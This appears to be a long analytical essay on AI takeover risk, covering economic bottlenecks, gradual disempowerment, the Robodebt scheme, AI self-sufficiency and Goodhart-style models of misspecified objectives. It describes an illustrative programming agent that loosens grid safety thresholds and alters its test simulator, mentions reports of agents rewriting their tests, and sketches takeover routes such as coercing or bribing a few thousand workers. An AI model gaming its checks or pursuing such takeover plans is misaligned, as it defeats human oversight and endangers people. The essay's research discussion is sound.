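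If the stock of capital is fixed, however, the share of tasks that people do falls as a power of time, which is much slower than exponential decay. For example, if their share is inversely proportional to time and is 10 per cent after ten years, it will still be 5 per cent after twenty years and 1 per cent after a hundred. If it instead halved every ten years from that 10 per cent, it would be about 0.02 per cent after a hundred. Farboodi and colleagues find that growth still becomes explosive once businesses can reinvest their output in more capital.

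### Who makes the decisions

A machine can take over work on a task while people keep making the important decisions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this will generally happen. They distinguish inventing an AI method from developing useful products and from the adoption of those products, and they expect adoption to be slow even when invention is fast. Factories took decades to get much benefit from electric motors because they first had to rearrange their buildings and the way people worked.

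Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most serious. An AI model can perform impressively in a test and still be too unreliable for a hospital or a power station. Organisations are legally liable for the damage they cause, and regulators can demand evidence before allowing a product into use. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think that a growing share of human work will consist of specifying what AI systems should do and supervising them. They see control as mostly a matter of familiar methods, such as audits, limits on access and systems that fail safely.

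In one of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples, concern about reliability and liability did not keep a poor system out of a job where mistakes are dangerous. A company called Epic sold American hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals had already adopted it when outside researchers found that it missed two thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor use the tool to show how badly a model can do outside the conditions in which its developers tested it.

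*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence without any AI system seizing it. A company might let software handle routine purchases, then contracts, then strategy, because each step saves money and competitors are doing the same. Governments might similarly hand over tax, policing and the drafting of laws. Each handover looks reasonable by itself, and an organisation that refuses risks falling behind.

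Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need them. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. Governments funded by oil need their citizens less and often treat them worse. If AI supplied the labour, the tax revenue and the defence, this reason to look after citizens would weaken everywhere at once. Companies that grew rich through AI could also use their money to influence the laws meant to restrain them. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end with people permanently unable to influence their own future.

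Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a company that hands decisions to a system it can't control is likely to lose money, so competition should favour control as well as speed. Regulation can encourage control where competition does not. They count slow social harms such as inequality, concentration of power and democratic decline among the risks of AI, but think ordinary politics is better suited to these problems than plans for a superintelligence are.

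A defender of Kulveit and colleagues can reply that this answer assumes that AI will remain unreliable. Once a system makes fewer mistakes than the official who supervises it, the official's corrections do more harm than good on average, and liability becomes a reason to defer to the system. For example, a hospital that let a doctor overrule a better diagnostic system might have to justify that decision in court.

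In the bottleneck model, income shifts to the people doing the tasks that remain scarce, a point neither side of this dispute emphasizes. At σ = 0.5 with a = 0.5, the people doing the second group of tasks start with half of all income. As the first group becomes unlimited, its price falls to zero and their share rises to 100 per cent. Jones and Tonetti get the same result when 3 per cent of tasks always need people, with the share going to the owners of machines falling to zero. If machines can do every task, the owners' share rises to 100 per cent instead. A lasting bottleneck would therefore keep governments dependent on their citizens for taxes, and this half of the mechanism in *Gradual Disempowerment* would fail.

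People could keep well-paid jobs and still hand decisions over to software, such as what prices to set, which loans to grant and which suppliers to choose. Their ability to take those decisions back would depend on whether anyone still knew how to make them and whether the law allowed it.

### A crude system with a government's authority

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits. Its software was so simple that it would count as AI only under a broad definition, but the scheme shows what can happen when an institution gives its authority to an automated system with an obvious weakness.

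The amount people could claim depended on their earnings in each fortnight. The tax office had records of their pay from employers, often as one total for the year. From 2015, the government began using software that spread this total evenly over the period it covered and compared the result with the earnings people had reported.

Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100 that fortnight. (These rules are invented to keep the sums simple.) Someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when they claim the benefit. They report everything correctly and receive $6,500 over 13 fortnights. The software averages their $26,000 of earnings over all 26 fortnights and gets $1,000 a fortnight. At that income the benefit would have been only $50 a fortnight, or $650 over the 13 fortnights, so the software calculates a debt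 of $5,850 even though the person owes nothing.

Officials used to investigate such mismatches themselves, for instance by asking employers for records. Under Robodebt, the person who received the letter had to explain the mismatch, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier. If they couldn't explain it or didn't reply, the averaged figure could become a debt. Because officials had much less work to do on each case, the number of cases rose from roughly 20,000 a year to roughly 20,000 a week at the scheme's peak.

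The restaurant can't serve customers without waiters, but the department could still send the letters and collect the money without investigators. It needed to establish that a debt existed to make a fair decision, but not to issue one. A bottleneck limits an institution only if the institution can't skip that step, and here the government had a financial reason to skip it. The people the scheme accused had to do the missing investigative work themselves, without pay and often without the necessary records.

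Several of the safeguards that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on were in place. According to the Royal Commission's report on the scheme (2023), government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging earnings in this way would be unlawful unless the legislation changed, but the proposal to Cabinet did not mention this. In 2017, a member of an administrative tribunal ruled several times that debts calculated by averaging had no legal basis. The department did not appeal, so the question did not reach a higher court, and the scheme continued. In November 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that the debt of one recipient, Deanna Amato, was unlawful.

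By then the scheme had claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$750 million, according to the judge who approved a settlement in 2021. The Royal Commission called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard from mothers whose sons had killed themselves after the scheme pursued them for debts.

Robodebt closely fits parts of the opposing argument. The scheme's goal of saving money left out whether the debts were real (O1), and the state's power to collect debts supplied the resources (O3). The case provides no evidence for O2, the claim that a capable optimiser will sacrifice whatever its objective omits, because the software optimised nothing. Officials and ministers chose and defended the method. Still, software that could only divide and compare numbers caused a large harm, so the weak-points argument can't rest on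 the assumption that an incompetent system will be harmless.

The case also gives some support to those who expect people to stay in charge, since a lawsuit ended the scheme and the government repaid the money. That took four years, even though the flaw was simple enough for a lawyer to explain in a paragraph. A flaw in a system that had learned its own rules from millions of past cases would be harder to find and prove, and harder still if the lawyers, the tribunal and the department all relied on similar systems to check it.

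## Whether AI systems could keep running without people

The Australian government could run Robodebt without investigators, but every AI system still needs electricity. P3 of the weak-points argument lists material support, such as electricity, among the things a takeover needs, and for now people supply nearly all of that support.

### The dependence argument

In 2022, Yudkowsky compared losing a conflict with a very capable AI system to everyone on earth dropping dead in the same second. The research group AI Impacts answered him in the essay *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for transformative AI). The essay argues that both sides can lose a conflict, and that if everyone died in a world like today's, the AI system would probably not last long either.

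One argument is that an AI system that killed all the people who supply its electricity and chips would destroy its own means of survival. Data centres take electricity from a grid, which needs people to run the power stations, replace broken parts and manufacture the replacements. The chips wear out too. AI Impacts puts the life of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models, at about five to seven years. Replacing them depends on one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Only a few companies, in different parts of the world, can carry out each step. Their engineers learn much of the job through apprenticeship and experience, and other organisations have struggled to copy this expertise.

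Chip lifetime is the least certain part of the argument. People who reject the argument say GPUs can last for decades. The two figures could both be right if the shorter one describes chips under constant heavy use and the longer one describes chips that somebody keeps cool and clean. Chip lifetime matters little for a system on the public grid, because the grid would fail long before the chips did.

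AI Impacts considers several objections. A very capable system might work out how to run power stations and chip factories by itself, but relying on those skills before testing them would put its future at risk. It could test them first, but people would notice a system manufacturing chips much more easily than one lying about its goals. It could persuade or enslave the skilled workers until it had learned their jobs, but it would need a great many people in many countries to cooperate. It might not care about surviving, but then it would have less reason to seize power, since the usual argument that an AI would take over assumes it has long-term goals.

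AI systems could eventually get most of the practice they need to keep running without people from commercial contracts, in public and with their customers' approval. A power company might want robots that can replace a pump, and a chipmaker might want software that can adjust its machines. The reply about testing assumes that practice would look suspicious. AI Impacts says that asking a system to prove it could recreate itself would be obviously dangerous, but no single customer has to ask for that.

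### Self-sufficient AI

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) proposed a milestone for the end of this dependence. A population of AI systems is self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. The population includes the chips, factories, power stations and robots that the systems rely on. Current systems clearly aren't self-sufficient. Systems that were might at first fit more copies onto the same chips by improving their software. Eventually, Cotra says, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build somewhere to put them. They would also have to survive shortages, pollution from their own industry and perhaps geomagnetic storms.

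To meet the definition, an AI system needs the physical means to do the work as well as the knowledge. If people still maintained power stations by hand, a system with complete knowledge of power stations might have no robots to maintain them after the people died. Cotra counts this requirement as an advantage of her definition, because she expects AI companies and chipmakers to race to automate their own work. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical obstacles would delay them by more than a couple of years once the technology was ready.

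Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debated when AI could become self-sufficient in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine *Asterisk*. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20 per cent.

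Lee's forecast rests largely on how slowly earlier machines spread. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where a company called Starship was delivering lunches with small wheeled robots that travel at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere. No major invention was missing, and Lee can't say exactly why they haven't spread further, though he suspects a combination of repairs, human labour and thin profits.

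### Hands, brains and repairs

Factories already make tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but the robots are not yet very useful. Cotra suspects that the main problem is their software, as she thinks it was for self-driving cars. If she is right, better software could quickly make many existing robots useful. Lee attributes more of the problem to their hardware. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking up an egg without crushing it requires exactly the right force, which people judge using the many touch sensors in their hands.

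In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks predicts that today's humanoid robots won't become dexterous, despite the hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars investors are spending to train them. Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, understood him to mean that engineers lack sensors good enough to record what a human hand feels, so they have no suitable training data. Other kinds of sensors might make up for this. Self-driving cars, for example, supplement their cameras, which are worse than human eyes, with radar and lasers.

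Remote control is one way to test whether software or hardware limits robots, because a human operator does the software's job. If existing hardware were good enough for most manual jobs, companies could already hire people in poor countries to operate robots in rich ones. Few seem to do so, which suggests that hardware is at least part of the problem, although expensive robots and slow connections might also explain it. Lee concedes that perfect hands may be unnecessary, since cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most tasks if people redesigned other machines to have bigger knobs.

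He worries more about durability. A human body can work for decades and heals when it gets cut. A robot isn't worth buying if it has to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor. Durability matters even more for self-sufficiency, because a population of robots can sustain itself only if each one does more work in its lifetime than it takes to replace it. Suppose that replacing a robot, including its share of the mining and chipmaking, takes 2,000 hours of robot labour. A robot that lasts 10,000 hours leaves 8,000 hours for running power stations and data centres. Robots that last 1,000 hours can't do enough work to replace themselves, however many are built.

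### How fast robot numbers are growing

Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate the trend in robot production once it was doubling every year and everyone agreed that the robots' bodies were good enough. Lee accepted that costs fall predictably after mass production begins, but he considered repairs a separate problem. He also expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a robot with all the necessary abilities to 100 million or a billion of them, and he doesn't think that robot exists yet.

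Production of humanoid robots is growing from a small base. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 shipped in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Most of the growth came from robots that guide visitors or serve customers in places such as theme parks and shops. In factories and warehouses, companies were still testing whether humanoids could do the work. Chinese companies made over 97 per cent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of the year, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). Anyone trying to build a robot workforce elsewhere would therefore have to import the robots or build a new industry.

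Figures from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) also suggest that these robots do little. DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja* reports the IFR's estimate that only about 7,000 humanoids went to buyers for industrial and professional use in 2025. Buyers wanted many of them for generating training data, and carmakers testing humanoids typically used fewer than ten. DCNews also reports Bank of America's forecast of 90,000 humanoid deliveries in 2026. To reach that number, makers would have to ship about 52,000 in the last quarter, more than three times as many as in the third.

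Conventional factory robots are far more common. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* puts the number in operation in 2025 at a record 5 million, up 9 per cent in a year. Factories installed more than 600,000 new ones that year. According to CursDeGuvernare's *Peste 5 mil. de roboți industriali activi în fabrici, la nivel global*, the IFR expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, or growth of about 7 per cent a year. At that rate, annual installations would take about ten years to double.

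If makers ship 50,000 humanoid robots in 2026 and double their output every year, they will have built 100 million by the end of 2036, close to the date by which Cotra thinks self-sufficiency is more likely than not. If output grows by 50 per cent a year instead, reaching that total will take until 2043. The usable workforce would be smaller in either case, because many of the robots would have worn out and others, such as theme-park guides, couldn't do jobs like repairing power lines.

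Some people expect a much faster change. In an interview summarized by Luisa Rodriguez, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagines superintelligent systems creating a robot economy within months, partly by converting car factories to make robots, as governments converted factories in wartime. His argument relies on cars and robots having similar components. But Elon Musk, whose company Tesla makes both, has said that almost all the parts of its Optimus robot are new and have no supply chain yet, according to Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят*. Brooks objects more broadly that technologies that reshaped the world economy, such as household electricity and container shipping, each took more than 50 years of continuous large-scale use to do so. But these technologies, like the tractors and typewriters in Jones and Tonetti's data, could not do research.

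### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. This is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing a job and find hard to put into words.

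Cotra gives two answers. Companies could train AI systems on these jobs while the experts are still there, because automating the work would be profitable. AI systems may also become so good at learning that they can read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee and Cotra disagree about how profitable the training would be. Lee points out that replacing a factory's workers saves their wages but doesn't necessarily make its machines run faster. Cotra expects the money to come from building more factories. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes most of the advanced chips for AI, is already struggling to meet demand, and a shortage of trained people makes it hard to expand outside Taiwan. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but he suspects that the scarce resource is the experts' knowledge, which would be hard to automate.

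If Cotra is right about the profits, the experts' knowledge would stop protecting people well before any conflict, because the experts would pass it on to AI systems as part of their jobs. Her second answer is more doubtful for chipmaking than for most work, because each trial can use expensive materials, and a system learning after people had died would have to master chipmaking before its existing equipment failed.

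### The last 1 per cent of each job

Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job and pay a person to do the rest. A specialised robot fixed to a factory floor is cheaper and more durable than a humanoid, but somebody has to bring it the parts. Automating this way can raise output enormously while leaving the system entirely dependent on people. A modern farm, for example, needs very few workers but would harvest nothing without them.

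The remaining work is also scattered. Someone has to climb a telephone pole, crawl under a building to connect a cable or clear a blockage in a particular mine in Chile. Suppose 100,000 mines, power stations and factories each need one person on site at all times. A week has 168 hours, so each site needs about 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, and all the sites together need about 420,000. Each person might have only ten minutes of work a day, but automating half of that work wouldn't reduce the number of people needed.

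Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over this leftover work. Developers automated arithmetic and chess separately, but language models later learned to write essays, program and answer history questions at about the same time, because their training covered many kinds of text. She thinks the automation of physical work could follow the same pattern. Lee therefore treats humanoids as the most important sign to watch. If robots in general improve quickly but companies buy few humanoids, he will conclude that people still have an essential role. Cotra would also accept specialised machines as evidence if they replaced more and more of the people in the supply chain.

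She would like someone to map that whole supply chain and count the people AI systems can't do without. She guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems. Lee thinks a society in which AI made every important decision would still need a similar number of people to do its physical work.

The number of people an AI system needs matters because a small workforce is much easier to control. Twenty million people are about one in 400 of the world's population, so a system that needed that many would have to keep much of the ordinary economy going. If it needed only 4,000, it could look for one suitable person in every two million. It could offer them a million dollars each, for $4 billion, or threaten their families. Cotra says that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could make a takeover feasible. That might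 happen many years before AI becomes fully self-sufficient.

### Doing without today's industry

AI systems could also become self-sufficient without building anything like the present economy. Cotra imagines superintelligent systems directing laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She finds it hard to be confident that this is very unlikely. Lee accepts that enough clever AI would probably find a way eventually, but he thinks it could take decades. Engineers can build aircraft that outperform birds in many respects, but they are nowhere near building an artificial bird that can land on a branch and use as little energy as a real one, and they may be just as far from building a living hand that heals.

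Another possibility needs no new technology. In this scenario, everyone has died and one AI system, as clever as John von Neumann, is running on a single chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots collect chips and panels from empty houses and later from data centres, and each new set runs another copy. They repair each other and build more robots from scrap. Solar panels can work for 30 years, so the system has time to learn. It wouldn't have to restore the current chip industry, because that industry developed to keep costs down. A slower method that draws circuits with a beam of electrons needs much simpler machines, and the system could fill huge warehouses with them.

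The usual answer is that the industrial base would decay before it could grow. On this view, power grids would start to collapse within days, generators would break within weeks or months, and the robots would need parts that nobody was making. One person who argued this way thought AI systems would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before they could keep producing robots, because they would have little computing power and the easily accessible resources would be gone. But the same person accepted that a system with its own solar panels could rebuild supply chains, though slowly and with difficulty. The collapse of the grid is therefore not a decisive objection, and even some large power stations might run unattended for weeks or months.

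Whether the base grows depends mostly on whether robots build each other faster than they break. Suppose a robot lasts six months on average and can build another in two. The number of robots then doubles about every two months, and two robots become two million in roughly three and a half years if there is enough scrap. If building one takes a year, the robots break faster than they can be replaced and the base dies out. Luck matters while the numbers are small. Even with a two-month build time, a base that starts with two robots has a one in nine chance of dying out if breakdowns and completions happen at random. Ten separate bases would almost never all die out by chance, but if they were all run by copies of one system, they might all make the same mistake.

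Nobody knows the real rates, and the story makes generous assumptions. Today's leading models run on many chips at once. If each chip draws 700 watts and a solar panel averages 70 watts over 24 hours, a single chip needs ten panels as well as batteries. The story also assumes that nobody is left to interfere. If 1 per cent of people survived, about 80 million would remain, and a few of them could easily wreck two robots. A system could in principle rebuild from scrap, but relying on that when it had a choice would be a huge risk.

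### Control without self-sufficiency

A system with long-term goals and a good understanding of its own needs therefore has a strong reason not to kill everyone while people still keep it running. But depending on people doesn't rule out taking control of them. P3 is right that a takeover needs material support, but people can provide it. Stalin ruled the Soviet Union while depending on millions of people for food, electricity and weapons. Cotra thinks AI systems might similarly take over the world and keep firm control while people did essential physical work. The systems might also make people build the robots that would replace them.

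Lee describes how such a society might look, with people wearing cameras and earpieces while an AI system tells them exactly what to do. He thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Most of the workers who sustain AI today don't need an AI system to direct or threaten them. A power station engineer, for example, keeps the station running because homes and hospitals need electricity, and the station also supplies a nearby data centre.

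An AI system that needs people to keep it running gives them only limited power over it. They could disconnect one data centre without cutting off a city's electricity, provided they knew where the system was running and had the authority to act. If copies were running in thousands of data centres that also handled payments and hospital records, disconnecting all of them would hurt people immediately. Workers who wanted to stop maintaining the system would also have to act together, and a system that controlled their wages or communications could make that difficult.

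An AI system's dependence on people protects them from extermination only if the system understands that it is dependent. P2 of the weak-points argument gives a reason to doubt that it would, since developers have little occasion to test whether a system knows what its survival requires. AI Impacts acknowledges that a system might kill everyone and destroy itself in the process, as some human murderers do. A system could also do this by mistake, because it overestimated its robots or never considered who repaired the grid. It would then stop working when the power failed, but only after it had killed everyone.

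## How a wrong objective behaves as ability grows

A system that killed everyone because it never considered who repaired the grid would have understood too little. The opposing argument is about a danger that may grow with ability. Its first two premises are that any objective leaves out some of what people value (O1) and that a capable optimiser sacrifices what the objective leaves out (O2).

Both premises are closely related to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, short waiting times may be a good sign of a well-run hospital until the government starts paying managers to shorten them. The managers then have a reason to turn away patients whose treatment would take a long time. The maxim doesn't cover how much damage this does, so several researchers have built mathematical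 models to find out when the damage is large.

### Running down what the objective omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who can change the world only through a robot. The person always prefers more of each of several features of the world. Resources are limited, so eventually more of one feature means less of another. The person can describe only some of the features to the robot, which then raises its score on those for as long as it can.

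Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of these four quantities, and limits on attention and screen space keep the sum of their squares at or below 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers put only revenue and engagement into the objective. The table follows such a system from an invented starting point.

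| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Score on the objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Even split | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system helps at first, because the website had too little revenue and engagement. After the even split, its score keeps rising while the total value falls, eventually leaving the designers worse off than when they started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that this happened whichever two features the designers chose.

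Any resources that go to an omitted feature could be used to raise the score instead, as with the river in the earlier paperclip example. So if the process settles down, it settles where every omitted feature is at its minimum. Whether this is a disaster depends on how people value the features and how far the omitted ones can fall.

Suppose x is the number of paperclips, which the objective counts, and y is the state of a river, which it omits. The two can add up to at most 10. Below zero the river is polluted, and each further unit of pollution allows one more unit of paperclips. If people cared only about the sum x + y, the system could swap one for the other forever and they would lose nothing. Suppose instead that their loss is

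2<sup>−x</sup> + 2<sup>−y</sup>,

so that a unit of either matters more when they have less of it. An even split gives a loss of 1/16. If y can't fall below 0, the system finishes with x at 10 and a loss of about 1. If y can fall to −10, the loss is about 1,000.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this. Their main condition is roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the set of possible states at least as good as any given level must be compact, meaning closed and bounded.) The condition holds in the second version of the river example but not in the first, where people cared only about the sum. When it holds, optimizing any objective that omits a feature eventually lowers people's welfare below any given level, provided that the omitted feature can fall far enough.

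That proviso matters for O3, the premise that the loss is large. A recommendation system, for example, can reduce diversity only until everyone sees the same video. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) was accepted at NeurIPS, and one reviewer similarly wrote in the conference's published reviews that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if it can reach an arbitrarily bad state. NeurIPS also recorded a concern about how well the results apply to current real-world settings. The theorem doesn't establish how bad a state any particular system can reach, which depends on the system's resources and what it can do with them.

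### When people need what the objective omits

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, adapt the model to a case where people need the omitted good to stay alive. ("p(doom)" is an informal name for the probability that AI ends in human extinction or something comparably bad.) A superhuman AI system runs the whole economy, which grows according to

growth in machines = output − C<sub>1</sub> − C<sub>2</sub> − wear and tear.

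C<sub>1</sub> is consumption included in the objective, and C<sub>2</sub> is consumption left out of it, such as fresh water, oxygen or a survivable air temperature. Providing C<sub>2</sub> uses up output without raising the score, so the system cuts it to the minimum, typically zero, and everyone dies. The system would do this even for a tiny gain, for example if keeping the air breathable took only 0.1 per cent of output.

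The deaths might follow a long period of prosperity. C<sub>1</sub> and C<sub>2</sub> may at first be inseparable, as when the food people enjoy also contains the nutrients they need. People would then live well until the system discovered a technology to supply one without the other, so decades of good results would be weak evidence that the objective was safe.

An objective can also include things it should leave out. Growiec and Prettner give the example of a new, addictive drug that nobody had encountered when the system's goals became fixed. The system treats the drug as one more good to supply.

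These results concern objectives that give a necessary good no weight. Even a small weight can make a great difference. Suppose a system divides a budget between x and y, where y is what people need to survive, and maximises log x + 0.001 log y. It will spend about 0.1 per cent of the budget on y, which is enough if people need 0.05 per cent but not if they need 1 per cent. Objectives learned from human ratings probably undervalue many things and omit fewer, because ratings reflect concerns that people would struggle to list, although people can't rate effects they don't see.

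Growiec and Prettner's model also starts at the moment of takeover, so it bears on Pr(L given T), the chance of the largest catastrophe once a takeover has happened. A defender of the weak-points argument could accept the whole model and still deny that a takeover will happen.

### How much information a safe objective needs

Designers could try to include everything important in the objective. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) examine how much information that would take.

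In the model, an outcome is a complete history of events, such as every request, test result and log entry in the life of a software project. The true reward is a number between −1 and 1 that represents how much the designer wants an outcome. The agent receives an approximation of it, called the proxy reward, which could come from a formula, a set of human ratings or a written list of principles. The agent knows how its environment works and chooses the plan with the highest expected proxy reward.

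Both rewards are consequentialist, meaning they depend only on the outcome. An objective could instead depend on the agent's actions, for instance on how closely they imitate a person's. Designers have a strong reason to prefer consequentialist objectives, because they can reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it themselves.

Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe by comparison with two baselines:

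- The contemporary value is the best result to expect from a plan made in complete ignorance of the environment and the designer's wishes. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies on the floor. It is useless, but the world stays much as it was.
- The primordial value is the best result to expect when a fully informed agent pursues an objective unrelated to the designer's wishes. A superintelligent robot with a random objective might rearrange the world into something that nobody would recognise.

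A catastrophe is any performance below a safety threshold set between these two values, so it need not involve deaths. For an agent that looks after one company's records, a catastrophe might only be the loss of those records.

The attainability of an outcome is the chance that an agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. According to Theorem 1, a proxy reward that keeps the agent above the safety threshold must carry at least this much information about the true reward:

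(1 / p<sub>att</sub>) × D.

Here p<sub>att</sub> is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. D is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For a threshold v and a baseline b,

D = v log<sub>2</sub>(v/b) + (1 − v) log<sub>2</sub>((1 − v)/(1 − b)).

The baseline is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward that a random objective leads to. If the threshold is 0.5 and the baseline is 0.01, D is 2.82 − 0.49, or about 2.3 bits. The information required then depends entirely on attainability:

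| Attainability of the most attainable outcome | Minimum information in the objective |
|---|---|
| Certain | 2.3 bits |
| One in a million | 0.3 megabytes |
| One in a billion | 290 megabytes |
| One in 10<sup>12</sup> | 290 gigabytes |
| One in 10<sup>15</sup> | 290 terabytes |

Suppose the outcomes fall into a million groups and the agent will be able to reach only one of them. The designer doesn't know which one, so the objective has to pick out a good outcome in every group. Raising the chance of a good pick from 1 per cent to 50 per cent takes at least 2.3 bits per group, which multiplied by a million groups is at least 2.3 million bits.

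If people supply the information by choosing between pairs of outcomes, each choice provides at most one bit. A large company could collect 2.3 million choices. The amount of information in the last row of the table would require about 290,000 choices from every person on earth.

Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is too large to be practical. They suggest that describing a single outcome for a programming agent might take terabytes, and that the objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Their estimate assumes a baseline extremely close to zero, because D grows slowly as the baseline falls. Cutting the baseline from 0.01 to one in a million raises D only from 2.3 bits to about 9.

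Attainability matters much more, and nobody has measured it. A single outcome that the agent could always bring about would reduce the minimum to 2.3 bits, however unlikely all the others were. Leaving things as they are is not such an outcome, because an outcome in the model includes every detail of what happens, and no agent could guarantee all the details. A low minimum would mean only that the theorem gives no reason to think a short objective unsafe, not that the objective is safe.

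Theorem 1 also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is terrible gives no information about another that differs by a single log entry. People's values aren't like that. Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption by sorting outcomes into known groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same true reward, and rewards are independent between groups. The formula stays the same, but p<sub>att</sub> becomes the attainability of a whole group.

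How much this helps depends on whether similar outcomes are out of reach for the same reasons. Suppose a group contains 1,000 outcomes, each attainable in one environment out of 1,000. If they are all attainable in the same environment, the agent can reach the group only in that one, and the objective needs at least 2,300 bits. If each is attainable independently of the others, the agent can reach at least one of them in 63 per cent of environments, and the minimum falls to about 3.7 bits.

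Marklund and colleagues expect similar outcomes to be attainable in the same circumstances, so that grouping them does little to reduce the information required. That seems reasonable for narrow groups but doubtful for a broad one such as "the lights stay on and nobody gets hurt", which a capable agent could probably find some way to achieve in almost any weather. However, the theorem assumes the groups are known, and working out which outcomes people would consider equally good is a large part of the problem that O1 describes. The required information could therefore be a few bits or far more than anyone could collect, and the theorem can't narrow this down without an estimate of how attainable realistic groups are.

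Kovarik and colleagues doubt that simple models can settle the question of extinction. They argue that an informative model can't treat human concerns as basic quantities, since much of the danger comes from the difficulty of defining them. It must also let the agent dismantle almost anything and include outcomes that represent extinction. Each condition makes the model harder to solve. The recommendation example fails the first condition because it treats community well-being as a basic quantity. A realistic experiment, meanwhile, might require building the dangerous system.

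### When less ability is safer

Marklund and colleagues illustrate their result with a programming agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. An agent that did nothing would leave the grid as it was. One that made random changes would do little harm, because even getting a change accepted would take considerable skill.

Suppose the agent is capable and its objective rewards fewer outages and good results in periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, so there are fewer outages. To keep passing the tests, it also alters the simulator. The operators see better figures on both measures, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout has risen sharply. Marklund and colleagues compare this to recent reports of AI agents changing the tests meant to check their code.

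Theorem 1 is about an agent that finds the best possible plan, but the example requires far less ability, since a fairly ordinary programmer could loosen a threshold. The example also depends on people rejecting bad changes from an incompetent agent. In the Robodebt case, the Australian government issued debt notices based on a crude calculation, so the crudeness didn't prevent harm.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited ability can make a poor objective useful, a result they call Goldilocks' law. Their agent starts with a set of plans chosen in ignorance and shifts towards those that score well on the proxy. The chance that it picks a given plan is proportional to

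starting probability × e<sup>λ × proxy score</sup>,

where λ is the optimisation pressure. At zero the agent ignores the proxy, and at very high values it almost always picks the plan with the top score.

Imagine 1,000 equally likely plans for the grid. Of these, 899 change nothing important, and each has a true reward of 0.5 and a proxy score of 0. Another 100 repair real faults, and each has a true reward of 0.8 and a proxy score of 1. The last plan loosens the safety thresholds and has a true reward of −1 and a proxy score of 2.

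| Optimisation pressure (λ) | Chance of loosening the thresholds | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.53 |
| 2 | 3% | 0.58 |
| 5 | 58% | −0.26 |
| 10 | 99.5% | −0.99 |

A little pressure makes the agent more useful, because repairs are common and score fairly well, but a lot of pressure leads it to the rare plan that scores best. Developers already limit the pressure, for example by keeping a language model close to its original version during later training or by stopping the training early. Goldilocks' law shows that a suitable proxy and a safe level of pressure exist, but not how to find them. A company that stops at a safe level also gives up some of what a more capable system could do.

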